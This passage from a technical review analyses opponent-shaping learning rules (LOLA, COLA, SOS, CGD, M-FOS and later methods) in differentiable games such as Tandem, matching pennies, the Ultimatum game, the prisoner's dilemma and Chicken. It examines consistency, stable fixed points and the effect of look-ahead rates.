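Small look-ahead rates show what survives. Take any game and a consistent pair that approaches naive learning, in both value and slope, as α shrinks. At a stable fixed point the players' own gradients are zero, and the other player's step is tiny, so the gradient and middle terms nearly vanish. What remains of player 1's step is, to leading order,

α²(∇₁₂L²)∇₂L¹

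This is LOLA's shaping term, and consistency changes only the smaller corrections, of order α³ and above. If the shaping term is not zero at a stable fixed point, consistent agents with a small enough α will leave that point just as LOLA agents do. Proposition 4.6 concerns a single game, but this calculation suggests the problem is common.

The shaping term survives because each player still differentiates through the other's response. In Tandem at α = 0.1, consistent players stop at s = 1.17, where each correctly predicts that the other won't move. Each player's own gradient is 0.34, so easing off would lower its loss if the other stayed still. But player 1 expects player 2 to advance by 0.146 for every unit player 1 eases off. Each unit of that advance would raise player 1's loss by about 2.34, so the expected increase is 0.146 × 2.34 = 0.34, which cancels the gain.

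The number 0.146 correctly describes player 2's rule. But player 1 still expects the reaction one step too early, which is the timing error Letcher and colleagues found in LOLA. Both players make this mistake at once, so each acts as though it moved first and the other followed.

Letcher had already listed this as the first cause of LOLA's failure in the Humility game and the naive-learner assumption as the second. A consistent rule removes only the second cause. The result therefore contradicts the claim that inconsistency is the cause, but it fits the fuller account in Letcher's thesis quite well.

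Letcher also defends the timing on the grounds that, if the learning rate is small, parameters change little from one step to the next, so the calculation is a good approximation to shaping the other player's next step. In Tandem, player 1 does influence player 2, and in the long run the influence is much larger than the 0.146 in player 1's calculation. Suppose player 1 moves forward by 0.1 from the resting point and stays there while player 2 keeps following its consistent rule. Player 1's loss first rises by about 0.04. Player 2 then backs off a little at each step until the sum is 1.17 again, and player 1's loss ends up 0.2 lower than before the move.

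Player 1 can't count on being the only one to push. An agent that got the timing right and looked many steps ahead might push even harder, so I would be cautious about assuming that correcting the timing error would restore the fixed points. Willi and colleagues call the remaining arrogance a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

### Dropping or shrinking the shaping term

The simplest way to stop agents from leaving stable fixed points is to drop the shaping term. This turns LOLA into LookAhead, whose step is zero at every fixed point. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead also converges to stable fixed points from nearby starts in any differentiable game with thrice-differentiable losses, if α is small and the Hessian at the fixed point is invertible.

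But LookAhead loses LOLA's ability to shape an opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, which used 300 training runs, LookAhead agents mostly defected, as naive learners do, while LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat.

Letcher also considers a rule between the two, a "soft" second-order agent that predicts its partner will take a LOLA step, including the shaping, but does not itself try to shape the partner. This rule doesn't preserve stable fixed points either. But the thesis proves that when two such agents leave a Nash equilibrium, the first step lowers both losses if α is small and the matrices of mixed derivatives are invertible.

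The reason is that each agent's step away from the equilibrium helps the other. At the equilibrium, player 2's predicted step is the shaping term α²(∇₂₁L¹)∇₁L². Player 1's best reply to it is −α³(∇₁₂L¹)(∇₂₁L¹)∇₁L². The product of the two matrices is positive definite, so this reply always points partly in the direction that lowers L². Player 2's step lowers L¹ in the same way.

In Tandem at α = 0.1, agents using the Taylor version of this rule converge to s = 0.955, with a summed loss of −0.09. Each agent wrongly models the other as a LOLA agent, yet their summed loss is lower than the consistent pair's, which is 0.40.

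SOS takes the opposite approach to consistency. It repairs convergence but keeps the assumption that the other player is a naive learner. At each update, it computes the LookAhead step and adds LOLA's shaping term multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. Two tests set p. The first lowers p if the shaping term would otherwise turn the whole update against the LookAhead direction. The second makes p no larger than the squared length of ξ, the vector of the players' own gradients, once that length falls below a threshold b. Shaping therefore shrinks near a fixed point and is zero at the point itself. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small enough α, SOS converges locally to stable fixed points and can converge only to fixed points. In 300 Tandem runs at α = 0.1, SOS agents averaged a loss of 0 each and LOLA agents 4/9. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS matched LOLA. The guarantee depends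 on a small α, and SOS diverged when Willi and colleagues ran Tandem at α = 1.

### Are stable fixed points the right standard?

So far, leaving a stable fixed point has counted as a failure, as it does in much of the literature. Letcher et al.'s *Differentiable Game Mechanics* presents an algorithm intended to find such points, and *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still lists the failure to maintain them among LOLA's limitations.

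When there is a single loss, gradient descent almost never settles at a point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Letcher and colleagues argue that the standard, H ⪰ 0, is a minimum requirement for a method that generalises gradient descent. The standard is also practical, because one can check it from the players' gradients and the game's Hessian and prove convergence theorems about it. Finally, a player at a stable fixed point typically gains nothing by moving alone, so an update that moves the player needs some justification.

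The prisoner's dilemma is the obvious difficulty, because mutual defection behaves like a stable fixed point. Naive learners drift towards it, and their gradients shrink as they approach. (With log-odds as parameters, they reach it only in the limit.) A rule that preserved it perfectly would keep two defectors defecting for ever. Letcher and colleagues faced this problem and set b to 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, "intentionally small to avoid poor SFP", so that SOS would keep shaping until the gradients were very small. Their theorems hold for any b between 0 and 1, but they evidently expected the choice to affect which outcome the agents reach.

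However, SOS agents usually reach tit-for-tat from random starts, even though SOS would keep them at a bad fixed point if they were already there. Shaping can affect which stable fixed point agents reach. Letcher built a game to show this, with two stable fixed points. Each player's loss is about −3.86 at one and 0.09 at the other. In 300 runs from random starts near the origin, LOLA agents reached the better point every time, while naive learners reached it 48.7% of the time.

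A stronger objection is that leaving can be good for everyone. Letcher gives the example

L¹ = xy − y

L² = −xy + x

The origin is a stable fixed point, with losses of zero. LOLA agents leave it, and for any α below 1/2, both have lower losses at the point where their updates cancel. At α = 0.1, I get losses of −0.124 and −0.068. The linear consistent pair for this game also leaves the origin, with similar losses of −0.116 and −0.078. Testing only whether agents stay at the origin would count against both rules, even though they lower both agents' losses.

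The players' own gradients don't reflect the opportunity because the extra terms, −y in player 1's loss and x in player 2's, depend only on the other player's parameter and vanish when each player differentiates with respect to its own. LOLA's shaping term includes ∇₂L¹, so the extra terms do affect it.

For this reason Letcher suggests a different ideal, the local strong Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from which no small joint move makes every player better off. The origin in the last example is not one. However, some stable fixed points are not local strong Nash equilibria, and some local strong Nash equilibria are not stable fixed points. Also, no algorithm that uses only the players' own gradients and their derivatives can be guaranteed to find strong Nash equilibria, because those quantities omit terms needed to identify them. Letcher leaves the question to future work.

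If both riders in Tandem ease off slightly from any point on the line s = 1, both losses fall, so none of the game's stable fixed points is a strong Nash equilibrium. Under the stricter standard, the riders are therefore not wrong to leave these points, but consistent riders, like LOLA riders, go wrong by pushing forward instead of easing off.

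## In which games does consistency change the outcome?

In Tandem, consistency made a large difference at high look-ahead rates and very little at low ones. Willi and colleagues prove the same pattern for the Hamiltonian game (L¹ = xy, L² = −xy) in Proposition 4.7.

### The Hamiltonian and Balduzzi games

Naive learners spiral away from the origin in this game because, as *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) explains, their gradients rotate around the equilibrium instead of pointing towards it. A learning rule has to add an inward pull to reach the equilibrium.

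The only linear consistent pair does so:

f₁ = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²)

f₂ = −α(−x + 2αy)/(1 + 2α²)

To check it, we add f₂ to y. Player 2 ends up at (y + αx)/(1 + 2α²), so player 1's predicted loss is x(y + αx)/(1 + 2α²). The gradient with respect to x is (y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²), and multiplying by −α gives f₁. We can check the second equation the same way.

When both players use this pair, they move from (x, y) to

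((x − αy)/(1 + 2α²), (y + αx)/(1 + 2α²))

This is the point where two naive learners would land, but with its distance from the origin divided by 1 + 2α². Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)², which is below 1 for every positive α and keeps falling as α rises. A factor above 1 would mean the players move away from the equilibrium at the origin. For LOLA the factor is 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴, and for CGD the same kind of calculation gives 1/(1 + α²).

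| α | LOLA | CGD | Consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 53 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Although their forecasts are wrong, LOLA agents approach the origin slightly faster than consistent agents up to α ≈ 0.62. They diverge above α ≈ 0.87.

The proposition uses the threshold α > 1 for LOLA's divergence because the same argument also covers SOS. When SOS scales the shaping term by p, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − (1 + 2p)α² + (1 + p)²α⁴. For α above 1, this factor is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − α² + α⁴, which is still more than 1. Shrinking the shaping term therefore cannot stop SOS from diverging, because the remaining LookAhead step also overshoots.

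In the Hamiltonian game, CGD converges at every look-ahead rate even though it is not consistent. Schäfer and Anandkumar designed it for this, and their convergence results for zero-sum games in *Competitive Gradient Descent* improve as the interaction between the players gets stronger, without requiring smaller steps. Consistency is therefore one way to stay stable at a high look-ahead rate in this game, and another is to drop the shaping term and solve for both players' steps together.

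In the Balduzzi game, where L¹ = ½x² + 10xy and L² = ½y² − 10xy, solving the consistency equations as before gives a factor of

(1 − α)²(1 + 100α²)/(1 + 200α²)²

At α = 0.01 this is 0.951, the same as LOLA's to three decimal places. At α = 0.1 it is 0.18, compared with 0.41 for CGD and 2.02 for LOLA, which diverges.

Willi and colleagues ran COLA, LOLA, eighth-order LOLA, SOS and CGD at a low rate, 0.1 in the Hamiltonian game and 0.01 in the Balduzzi game. They ran only COLA at a higher rate as well, 0.9 in the Hamiltonian game and 0.1 in the Balduzzi game. They report that COLA at the higher rate converges considerably faster than the other methods, but do not say how many runs they did.

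The algebra shows that much of that speed comes from the rate. In the Hamiltonian game, the consistent rule takes 311 steps at α = 0.1 to reduce the players' distance from the origin to 1% of its starting value, and 7 steps at α = 0.9. CGD takes 926 steps at the low rate and 16 at the high one. In the Balduzzi game, raising the rate cuts the consistent rule from 186 steps to 6 and CGD from 307 to 11. CGD would therefore have had most of the published advantage too if it had run at the same rate as COLA. At the low rates, LOLA takes 307 steps in the Hamiltonian game and 183 in the Balduzzi game, slightly fewer than the consistent rule.

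For the remaining four games, there is no proof and no known formula for a consistent rule. The table shows the outcomes that Willi and colleagues describe at high look-ahead rates.

| Game | α | COLA | HOLA | LOLA | SOS | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 10 | converges | does not converge | mostly does not converge | mostly does not converge | not described |
| Ultimatum | 5 | fair split | not reliably fair | not reliably fair | not reliably fair | not reliably fair |
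| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | near-best total | diverges | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | defection |
| Chicken | 0.5 | swerve | swerve | exact: swerve; Taylor: crash | crash | swerve |

The outcomes for matching pennies and the Ultimatum game cover ten runs. Willi and colleagues do not clearly state the number of runs for play in the other two games.

### Matching pennies

In the single-round version, player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Each player has one parameter, the log-odds of heads. At equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2, so this parameter is zero.

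Close to the equilibrium, this game is almost the Hamiltonian game with a quarter of the interaction strength. Player 1's loss is approximately −θ₁θ₂/4 and player 2's is the opposite. The change of sign doesn't affect stability. A look-ahead rate of 10 therefore acts like 2.5 in the Hamiltonian game, far above the 0.87 at which LOLA becomes unstable.

Putting 2.5 into the formulas gives a factor of about 138 for LOLA and 0.04 for the consistent rule, which fits the experiments. COLA converged faster at α = 10 than at lower rates. The factor for CGD is 0.14, so CGD should also converge from nearby starts at this rate.

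Willi and colleagues used matching pennies for the one experiment that varies consistency while keeping the look-ahead rate fixed, at α = 10. They compared LOLA, several higher orders of LOLA and two versions of COLA, one trained for 800 steps and the other for 80,000. For each rule, they measured the consistency loss and how much the players' losses varied during learning. They averaged the results over ten runs, retraining COLA for each. More consistent rules tended to have less variable losses, which they describe as a potential benefit of consistency at high rates.

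This is the most direct evidence in the paper that consistency itself matters, but it has two weaknesses. First, low variance doesn't show that the players found the equilibrium, since two players stuck on always showing heads would also have steady losses. Second, at α = 10 each higher order of LOLA responds to a larger predicted step, so step length rises along with inconsistency, and long steps would make the losses erratic whatever the forecasts were. The two versions of COLA are a better comparison, although extra training changes the length and direction of a network's steps as well as its consistency.

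### The Ultimatum game

The fair split gives each player $5, and the unfair one gives player 1 $8 and player 2 $2. If player 2 rejects an unfair offer, neither player gets anything. If p is the probability of a fair proposal and q the probability that player 2 accepts an unfair one, the expected payoffs are

player 1: 5p + 8(1 − p)q

player 2: 5p + 2(1 − p)q

A naive player 2 always becomes more willing to accept $2, because it is better than nothing. A naive player 1 moves towards fairness only while q is below 5/8. So player 2 can get the fair split only by threatening to turn down the $2, and a naive gradient step never strengthens that threat.

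Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, used this version of the game before Willi and colleagues and plotted the directions in which different learners move. With a look-ahead rate of 1, a LOLA player 2 lowers its probability of accepting in some regions, because rejection gives player 1 a reason to be fair. SOS never does this in Hutter's version, where each player sets its own p. For player 2, the LookAhead direction is always towards accepting, and an SOS step always points at least partly in the LookAhead direction. Because player 2 has only one parameter, its SOS step must also be towards accepting.

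The look-ahead rate decides whether LOLA's threat is worth making. Working through the Taylor formula, player 2 becomes less willing to accept only if

αp²(1 − p)(50 − 32q) > 2

If both probabilities are 50%, this requires α above 0.47. Even at p = 2/3 and q = 0, where the left side is largest, α must be above 0.27. Player 2 therefore moves towards accepting from every starting point at α = 0.2, the lower of the two rates that Willi and colleagues tested. All the algorithms, including COLA, reached the unfair split at this rate.

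At α = 5, COLA was the only method to reach the fair split reliably. LOLA, fourth-order LOLA, SOS and CGD sometimes failed.

A hand calculation at this rate shows how exact LOLA's result can depend on the starting probabilities. If p and q both start at 50%, player 1 expects player 2 to become more willing to accept, so it moves sharply towards unfair offers. Player 2 expects player 1 to respond to a threat, so it moves sharply towards rejecting them. Because both players are arrogant at once, the expected payoffs drop from $4.50 and $3.00 to about $0.12 each after one step, with p at 2% and q below 0.1%. Player 1 then earns almost nothing from unfair offers, and it switches to fair ones over the next four steps.

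When the game starts instead at p = 27% and q = 73%, each one standard deviation from the centre of that player's starting distribution, player 1 again moves sharply towards unfair offers, but player 2's first step only lowers q to 37%. At the next step, p is so close to zero that player 2 can hardly influence it, so player 2 goes back to accepting and the players end at the unfair split. Whether LOLA's threat works depends on how far player 2 lowers q before player 1's parameter stops responding.

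COLA's reliability here is its clearest advantage over the other four methods at an equal look-ahead rate. It moves $3 from player 1 to player 2, which makes the split fairer but leaves the joint payoff at $10.

### The prisoner's dilemma

At α = 0.03, every algorithm that Willi and colleagues tested ended in mutual defection, as naive learners do.

At α = 1, the algorithms reach different outcomes. COLA agents come close to the best total payoff, −1 per round for each player, while CGD agents still defect. HOLA diverges and ends with high losses. SOS and both versions of LOLA, exact and Taylor, find tit-for-tat.

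Willi and colleagues describe COLA's policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) in two ways. In the paper's introduction, they write that COLA "does not find tit-for-tat in the IPD (unlike LOLA)". In the results section, they call its strategy qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat, though noisier, and they again call it similar in their conference slides. The two descriptions are compatible if the policy resembles tit-for-tat without matching it.

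Two players who always cooperate also get −1 each per round, so a near-best total doesn't show that either COLA player would punish a defector. Whether they would punish defection matters against other opponents. Playing COLA's final policies against a player who always defects would test this, but Willi and colleagues don't report doing so.

The comparison with LOLA is more informative about consistency. At the same rate, LOLA agents cooperate, and with a cleaner strategy, even though they mispredict each other. COLA's networks were also far from fully consistent in this game, so its good result would be little evidence that consistency helps even if LOLA had failed. The successful rules share a shaping term, which CGD lacks.

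### Chicken

If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. The payoffs sum to zero whenever at least one driver swerves, so the pair's total payoff depends only on whether they avoid the crash.

At high look-ahead rates, Taylor LOLA and SOS crash, while COLA, HOLA, CGD and exact LOLA swerve. The methods that swerve are not always more consistent than those that crash. At α = 0.5, SOS crashes with a consistency loss of 475, while CGD and fourth-order LOLA swerve with losses of 2,330 and 4,320. COLA also swerves, though it is far more consistent, with a loss of 0.03.

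This is the only game in which Willi and colleagues found that exact and Taylor LOLA learn differently. A one-step calculation shows why they might. Suppose α = 0.5 and both drivers start with a 50% chance of going straight.

1. Each driver expects to lose heavily from a crash, so a naive driver would lower its log-odds of going straight by 6.1. Player 1 predicts this step for player 2.
2. Exact LOLA works out what the step means for player 2's behaviour. Its chance of going straight would fall from 50% to 0.2%. The road looks clear, so player 1 raises its own log-odds by 0.27, to a 57% chance of going straight.
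3. Taylor LOLA instead extends the tangent line from the current point. At 50%, each unit of log-odds is worth 25 percentage points, so a fall of 6.1 takes player 2's chance of going straight to −103%.
4. With a negative probability in the formula, the cost of crashing turns into a huge reward for going straight. Player 1 raises its log-odds by 33.

Player 2 does the same, so both drivers now go straight with near certainty. Their gradients are then almost zero, so they stay there. Exact LOLA's step in the wrong direction is small enough that later updates can correct it.

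The gradient and middle terms alone would produce a step of +13 here, without any shaping. SOS therefore gives no protection against the crash, because it checks its step against the LookAhead direction, which already points towards the crash. CGD players, who solve for both steps together, each lower their log-odds by 1.5 from the same start.

Hutter found the same failure earlier, in a chicken game with milder payoffs: 30 each if both swerve, 40 and 0 if only one does, and −30 each for a crash. The agents in that study are transparent, meaning each can base its move on a prediction of the other's move as well as shape the other's learning. Hutter fixed each agent's own learning rate at 1, varied the look-ahead rate from 0.1 to 100, and ran 100 experiments of 1,000 updates at each value.

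With exact LOLA, one agent swerved and the other went straight at low look-ahead rates. At some intermediate rates, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome. With exact SOS, the outcome never differed significantly from the one at low rates. With the first-order versions and a large look-ahead rate, both LOLA and SOS agents went straight and crashed. Hutter's explanation, which the arithmetic above supports, is that each agent goes straight because it anticipates that the other will swerve.

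The crash that Willi and colleagues saw with SOS probably comes from the Taylor approximation that standard SOS uses, since exact SOS did not crash in Hutter's experiments. But the two studies used versions of chicken with different payoffs and different kinds of agent, so confirming this would require running exact SOS in the harsher game.

Hutter also paired LOLA agents with unequal look-ahead rates in Chicken. An agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against an agent with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. When the higher rate was 10, the advantage reversed, and the agent with the higher rate got 0.0 while the other got 40.0. Two agents with a rate of 3 got about 21 each, close to the 20 that naive learners average.

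### Consistency or a high look-ahead rate?

Willi and colleagues use a single α for both the look-ahead rate and the agent's own learning rate, so raising α gives shaping more weight and also makes the agent's steps larger. Identifying what consistency contributes requires separating it from both effects.

The look-ahead rate affects the outcome on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Ultimatum game, COLA does no better than its rivals at low look-ahead rates. Hutter isolates the effect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma between transparent agents by fixing their own learning rates at 1. Pairs of LOLA agents nearly always defected at low look-ahead rates, almost always cooperated at a rate of about 3, and cooperated less often at much higher rates. Results were similar in the iterated game.

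No agent in this experiment used a consistent rule, and a consistent agent could not use the best setting. An agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 expects its partner to move three times as far as a naive learner with the partner's real learning rate would. A consistent agent has to forecast the step its partner actually takes, so it cannot exaggerate the partner's response. If some exaggeration helps agents cooperate, consistency could make cooperation harder.

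A high rate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because COLA beats LOLA in matching pennies and the Ultimatum game when both use the same α. The remaining difficulty is step length, because the linear consistent step is just the LOLA step divided by 1 + 2α² in the Hamiltonian game and by 1 + 200α² in the Balduzzi game.

Suppose a LOLA agent in the Hamiltonian game kept α as its look-ahead rate but used α/(1 + 2α²) as its own learning rate, which would be 0.22 at α = 2. A pair of such agents would make the same moves as a consistent pair, and so converge just as fast, even though each still modelled the other as a naive learner. Proposition 4.7 holds because it doesn't let LOLA's two rates vary independently. In this game, consistency sets the step length automatically, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how strongly the players interact. The agents don't otherwise need an accurate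 model of each other.

The same explanation probably covers most of the result in matching pennies, because that game is nearly Hamiltonian around its equilibrium. It may or may not cover the Ultimatum game, where no formula for the consistent rule is available.

An experiment could settle this by computing both the COLA step and the LOLA step at every update, then combining the length of one with the direction of the other. Four kinds of agent, one for each combination of length and direction, would run from the same starting points.

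| | COLA's step length | LOLA's step length |
|---|---|---|
| COLA's direction | ordinary COLA | COLA, rescaled |
| LOLA's direction | LOLA, rescaled | ordinary LOLA |

If rescaled LOLA reached the fair split as reliably as COLA does, the benefit would come from the step length. The direction would matter if rescaled LOLA failed while rescaled COLA succeeded. A second test would extend the matching pennies experiment by stopping COLA's training at many points between 800 and 80,000 steps and matching step lengths at each. This would show whether play improves steadily as the consistency loss falls. Each competing method should also use its own best learning rate, with the look-ahead rate held fixed as in Hutter's experiments.

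These comparisons would need more runs. If all ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, and it would take 100 successful runs without a failure to lower that limit to 3%. The notebook in the *Accompanying repository for COLA* already runs the algorithms on these games, so the main work would be changing the update rules.

The same experiment should include mixed pairs, because Willi and colleagues report play only between agents that use the same rule. Hutter tried LOLA against SOS in Tandem, in 100 runs with all rates at 0.1. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but LOLA exploited SOS when the two were paired. LOLA was the better choice against either opponent, so choosing an algorithm was itself a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody seems to have tested whether a COLA agent would exploit a partner that uses a different rule or be exploited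 by it. COLA's forecasts would no longer be correct in such a match.

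## Can agents shape each other without assuming a learning rule?

LOLA and COLA both work from a formula for how the other agent learns. LOLA's formula is wrong in self-play, and COLA trains two networks until each has nearly the right one. An agent could also do without a formula by playing against co-players while they learn, observing how they change, and repeating whatever led to high returns later on. Most such methods have no consistency equation to solve, so how well two copies do together depends on the co-players they trained against.

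### Shaping as a game over many updates

M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treats shaping as a second game played on top of the first. One move in this "meta-game" is a whole episode of the ordinary game:

1. M-FOS sees the policies that both players used in the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next one.
2. Meanwhile, the other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
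3. They play the episode, and M-FOS's return from it is the reward for the move.

In the small games, a meta-episode has 100 such moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm or an evolutionary search trains a network to choose policies that give a high total reward. M-FOS can therefore accept a loss now to make its partner more cooperative many updates later. It never differentiates through the other agent's update, so it doesn't need to be given that agent's learning rule or payoffs. It does take the other agent's policy as input in the small games, but in the Coin Game it uses the record of the last episode instead.

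M-FOS has two training modes, which *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) counts as two different algorithms. In one, M-FOS trains against naive learners and usually learns to exploit them. In the other, two copies of M-FOS train against each other, which leads to reciprocity. The table gives the rewards that Lu and colleagues report. Where there are two numbers, the first is M-FOS's. The Coin Game scores are totals over a run of learning.

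| Game | M-FOS and a naive learner | Each of two M-FOS agents | Each of two LOLA agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.01 | −1.09 |
| Matching pennies | 0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.97, −1.03 | −0.01 | −85.96 |
| Coin Game | 44.26, −24.62 | 20.56 | not tested |

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between extortion and defection. The learner keeps adjusting to M-FOS's previous policy and ends up scoring below −2, the worst it could get by always defecting. Two M-FOS agents mostly end up playing tit-for-tat with each other.

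In Chicken, the LOLA pairs usually crash. Lu and colleagues give the formula for exact LOLA, but agents using exact LOLA swerved in the experiments by Willi and colleagues, so the crashes apparently depend on more than the Taylor approximation.

Lu and colleagues call M-FOS "consistent in self-play". This is true in one sense, because each copy learns from the updates its partner really makes. If training settled, each copy would have a good reply to the other's actual behaviour over 100 updates, and the pair would be at an equilibrium of the meta-game. But during training, each copy adjusts its network as if its partner's network were fixed, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-play here reduces to independent learning. The naive-learner assumption therefore remains, but it now applies to the networks that choose the policies rather than to the policies themselves.

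Independent learning is unstable, and its outcome depends on the starting point. Lu and colleagues therefore train M-FOS with only naive learners at first, then gradually replace them with copies of M-FOS. This schedule helps choose among the meta-game's equilibria, much as a COLA user has to choose among consistent pairs.

Lee and colleagues later trained M-FOS in two ways, either only on naive learners or with the self-play schedule. They scored self-play on a scale where 0 is the worst entrant in their tournament and 1 is the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained only on naive learners scored 0.005 with their own copies, while pairs from the self-play schedule scored 1.028, better than any entrant. The schedule was less reliable in the Coin Game, where Lee and colleagues ran the original code three times and got scores of 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4, compared with the published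 20.56. The partners in each of these self-play pairs had trained together, so the scores don't show how M-FOS would do with a copy from a separate run.

A later method, SHAPER, simplifies M-FOS by replacing its two levels with a single recurrent network (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*). In Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS had the two lowest self-play scores in the tournament. Lee and colleagues suspect that both had learned mainly to exploit, because they trained only with naive learners.

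*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies the same approach to a small language model. The paper's main experiments in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken pair a shaper with a naive learner, so they provide little evidence about how two shapers would interact. The shaper updates its weights once every five episodes, while its partner updates after every episode. Two such shapers would both keep their weights fixed during those five episodes, so each would face a kind of partner it had not trained with.

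### Valuing policies by where learning leads

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) stay closer to COLA in *Meta-Value Learning*. For each player, a network learns the "meta-value" of a pair of policies, which is their current return plus the discounted returns they will lead to as both players keep learning. Each player then moves its policy along the gradient of its own meta-value. The method takes both players' parameters as input and, like COLA, must be fitted to each game.

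The case for calling it consistent comes from the way the networks train. Starting from fresh policies, all players follow the gradients of the current networks for a number of steps. Training then reduces the gap between each value before a step and the return plus the discounted value after it. If the gap is zero everywhere, the values take account of the steps that both players really make. In terms of losses, with θ for both players' parameters and f for both players' steps, player 1's condition is

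W¹(θ) = L¹(θ) + γW¹(θ + f(θ)), where f₁ = −α∇₁W¹

Player 2's condition has the same form. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later losses count, and γ = 0 gives naive learning.

This is another consistency equation, with a longer horizon. The unknown function appears on both sides, together with its derivatives, and the training gap plays the part of COLA's consistency loss. COLA measures its loss at policies drawn at random from a fixed region, while this method measures the gap along the paths that learning takes. (A second version assumes nothing about how the other players move and learns one player's value from whatever steps they take.)

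So if training succeeds, two players predict each other correctly. To see whether that also makes them less arrogant, we can solve the equation for the Tandem game, where L¹ = s² − 2x, L² = s² − 2y and s = x + y.

1. Try W¹ = as² + bs + cx + d, with y in place of x for player 2.
2. Both riders then step by −α(2as + b + c), which turns s into us plus a constant, with u = 1 − 4αa.
3. Matching the terms in x gives c = −2/(1 − γ), and matching the terms in s² gives a = 1 + γau².
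4. Matching the terms in s and setting the step to zero gives the resting point, s = 1 + 2αaγ/(1 − γ).

At α = 0.1, the riders rest at s = 1.23 if γ is 0.5 and at s = 3.30 if γ is 0.9. LOLA riders rest at 1.31, and riders using COLA's well-behaved consistent rule rest at 1.17. Patient riders who predict each other perfectly therefore push much harder than LOLA riders. Part of the difference comes from longer steps, because a value that adds up many losses has a steeper gradient. But even with α cut to 0.01, the patient riders rest at 1.57. They keep pushing because easing off would bring the partner forward, and they count the resulting loss at every later step.

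The equation also has more than one solution. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, another value function of the same form brings the riders to rest near s = 9.7. A trained network would only approximate either solution, and the problems may be milder in games other than Tandem. Still, a longer horizon and correct forecasts don't by themselves remove the two problems that COLA left open.

### Working out the co-player during the game

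Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, drop both the formula and the separate meta-game in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They object that earlier methods rely on "hardcoded, often inconsistent, assumptions" about how co-players learn. They argue that methods that differentiate through the co-player's update become inconsistent when the co-player is also learning-aware, and cite COLA as an example, although COLA was designed to remove this inconsistency. They also object that M-FOS and its successors divide agents into naive learners, which update often, and meta-learners, which update slowly.

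Their agents are recurrent networks that remember every earlier round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Such a network can adapt to its partner during the game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In training, an agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must infer this from the partner's moves.

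With this mixture, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation one stage at a time.

- They trained an agent only on the fixed strategies. It learned to find a good reply to each of them within a single game.
- They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms.
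- They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

An agent that adapts within a game is in effect a naive learner on a short timescale, and its weight updates shape other agents on a longer one. Two copies of such an agent are therefore each a naive learner and a shaper at the same time.

The cooperation depends on the training mixture. Agents ended in mutual defection without the fixed strategies, and they also defected when they were told at the start who their partner was. For one of the two training algorithms, removing the fixed strategies also changed the pretraining data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed strategies. With the other algorithm, a standard actor-critic method, pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned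 to defection.

Weis and colleagues also give their own fixed-point condition for the first algorithm. This algorithm trains a network to predict the whole record of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent then simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards the moves that turn out best. The condition, called a predictive equilibrium, holds when each agent's network is the best predictor available to it of the games that all the agents then produce.

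Whether COLA's equations have a solution in general games is an open question. Weis and colleagues prove that, under standard continuity assumptions, there is a mixed predictive equilibrium, in which agents may randomise over networks. They also prove that there is a local predictive equilibrium, in which no small change to a network improves its predictions to first order.

These conditions are weaker than COLA's. A local equilibrium can include poor predictors. Even perfect prediction applies only to games that occur, so it need not cover how a partner would respond to a move that nobody makes.

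Permanent defection can also meet the condition. The agent multiplies the predicted probability of each move by a factor that depends on how good the move looks, so a move with probability zero stays at zero. If both agents' networks predict defection with certainty, both agents defect and both predictions come true. The same is true if both networks predict permanent cooperation. Both outcomes meet the condition, so which one the agents reach has to depend on training.

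### Learning the update rule itself

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns an update rule, as COLA does, but trains it for reward. After each 20-round match, a network takes the agent's payoffs and record of the match as input and changes the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each of the five situations a player can face. The network has no access to the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. Training maximises the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches that starts from a random policy.

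In the first stage of training, the partners are 40% self-play, 40% naive learners, 10% strategies that almost always cooperate and 10% that almost always defect. In six further rounds, Lee and colleagues train new opponents to exploit the current rule and add them to the mixture. The partners are then 30% exploiters, 30% self-play, 25% naive learners and 15% fixed strategies.

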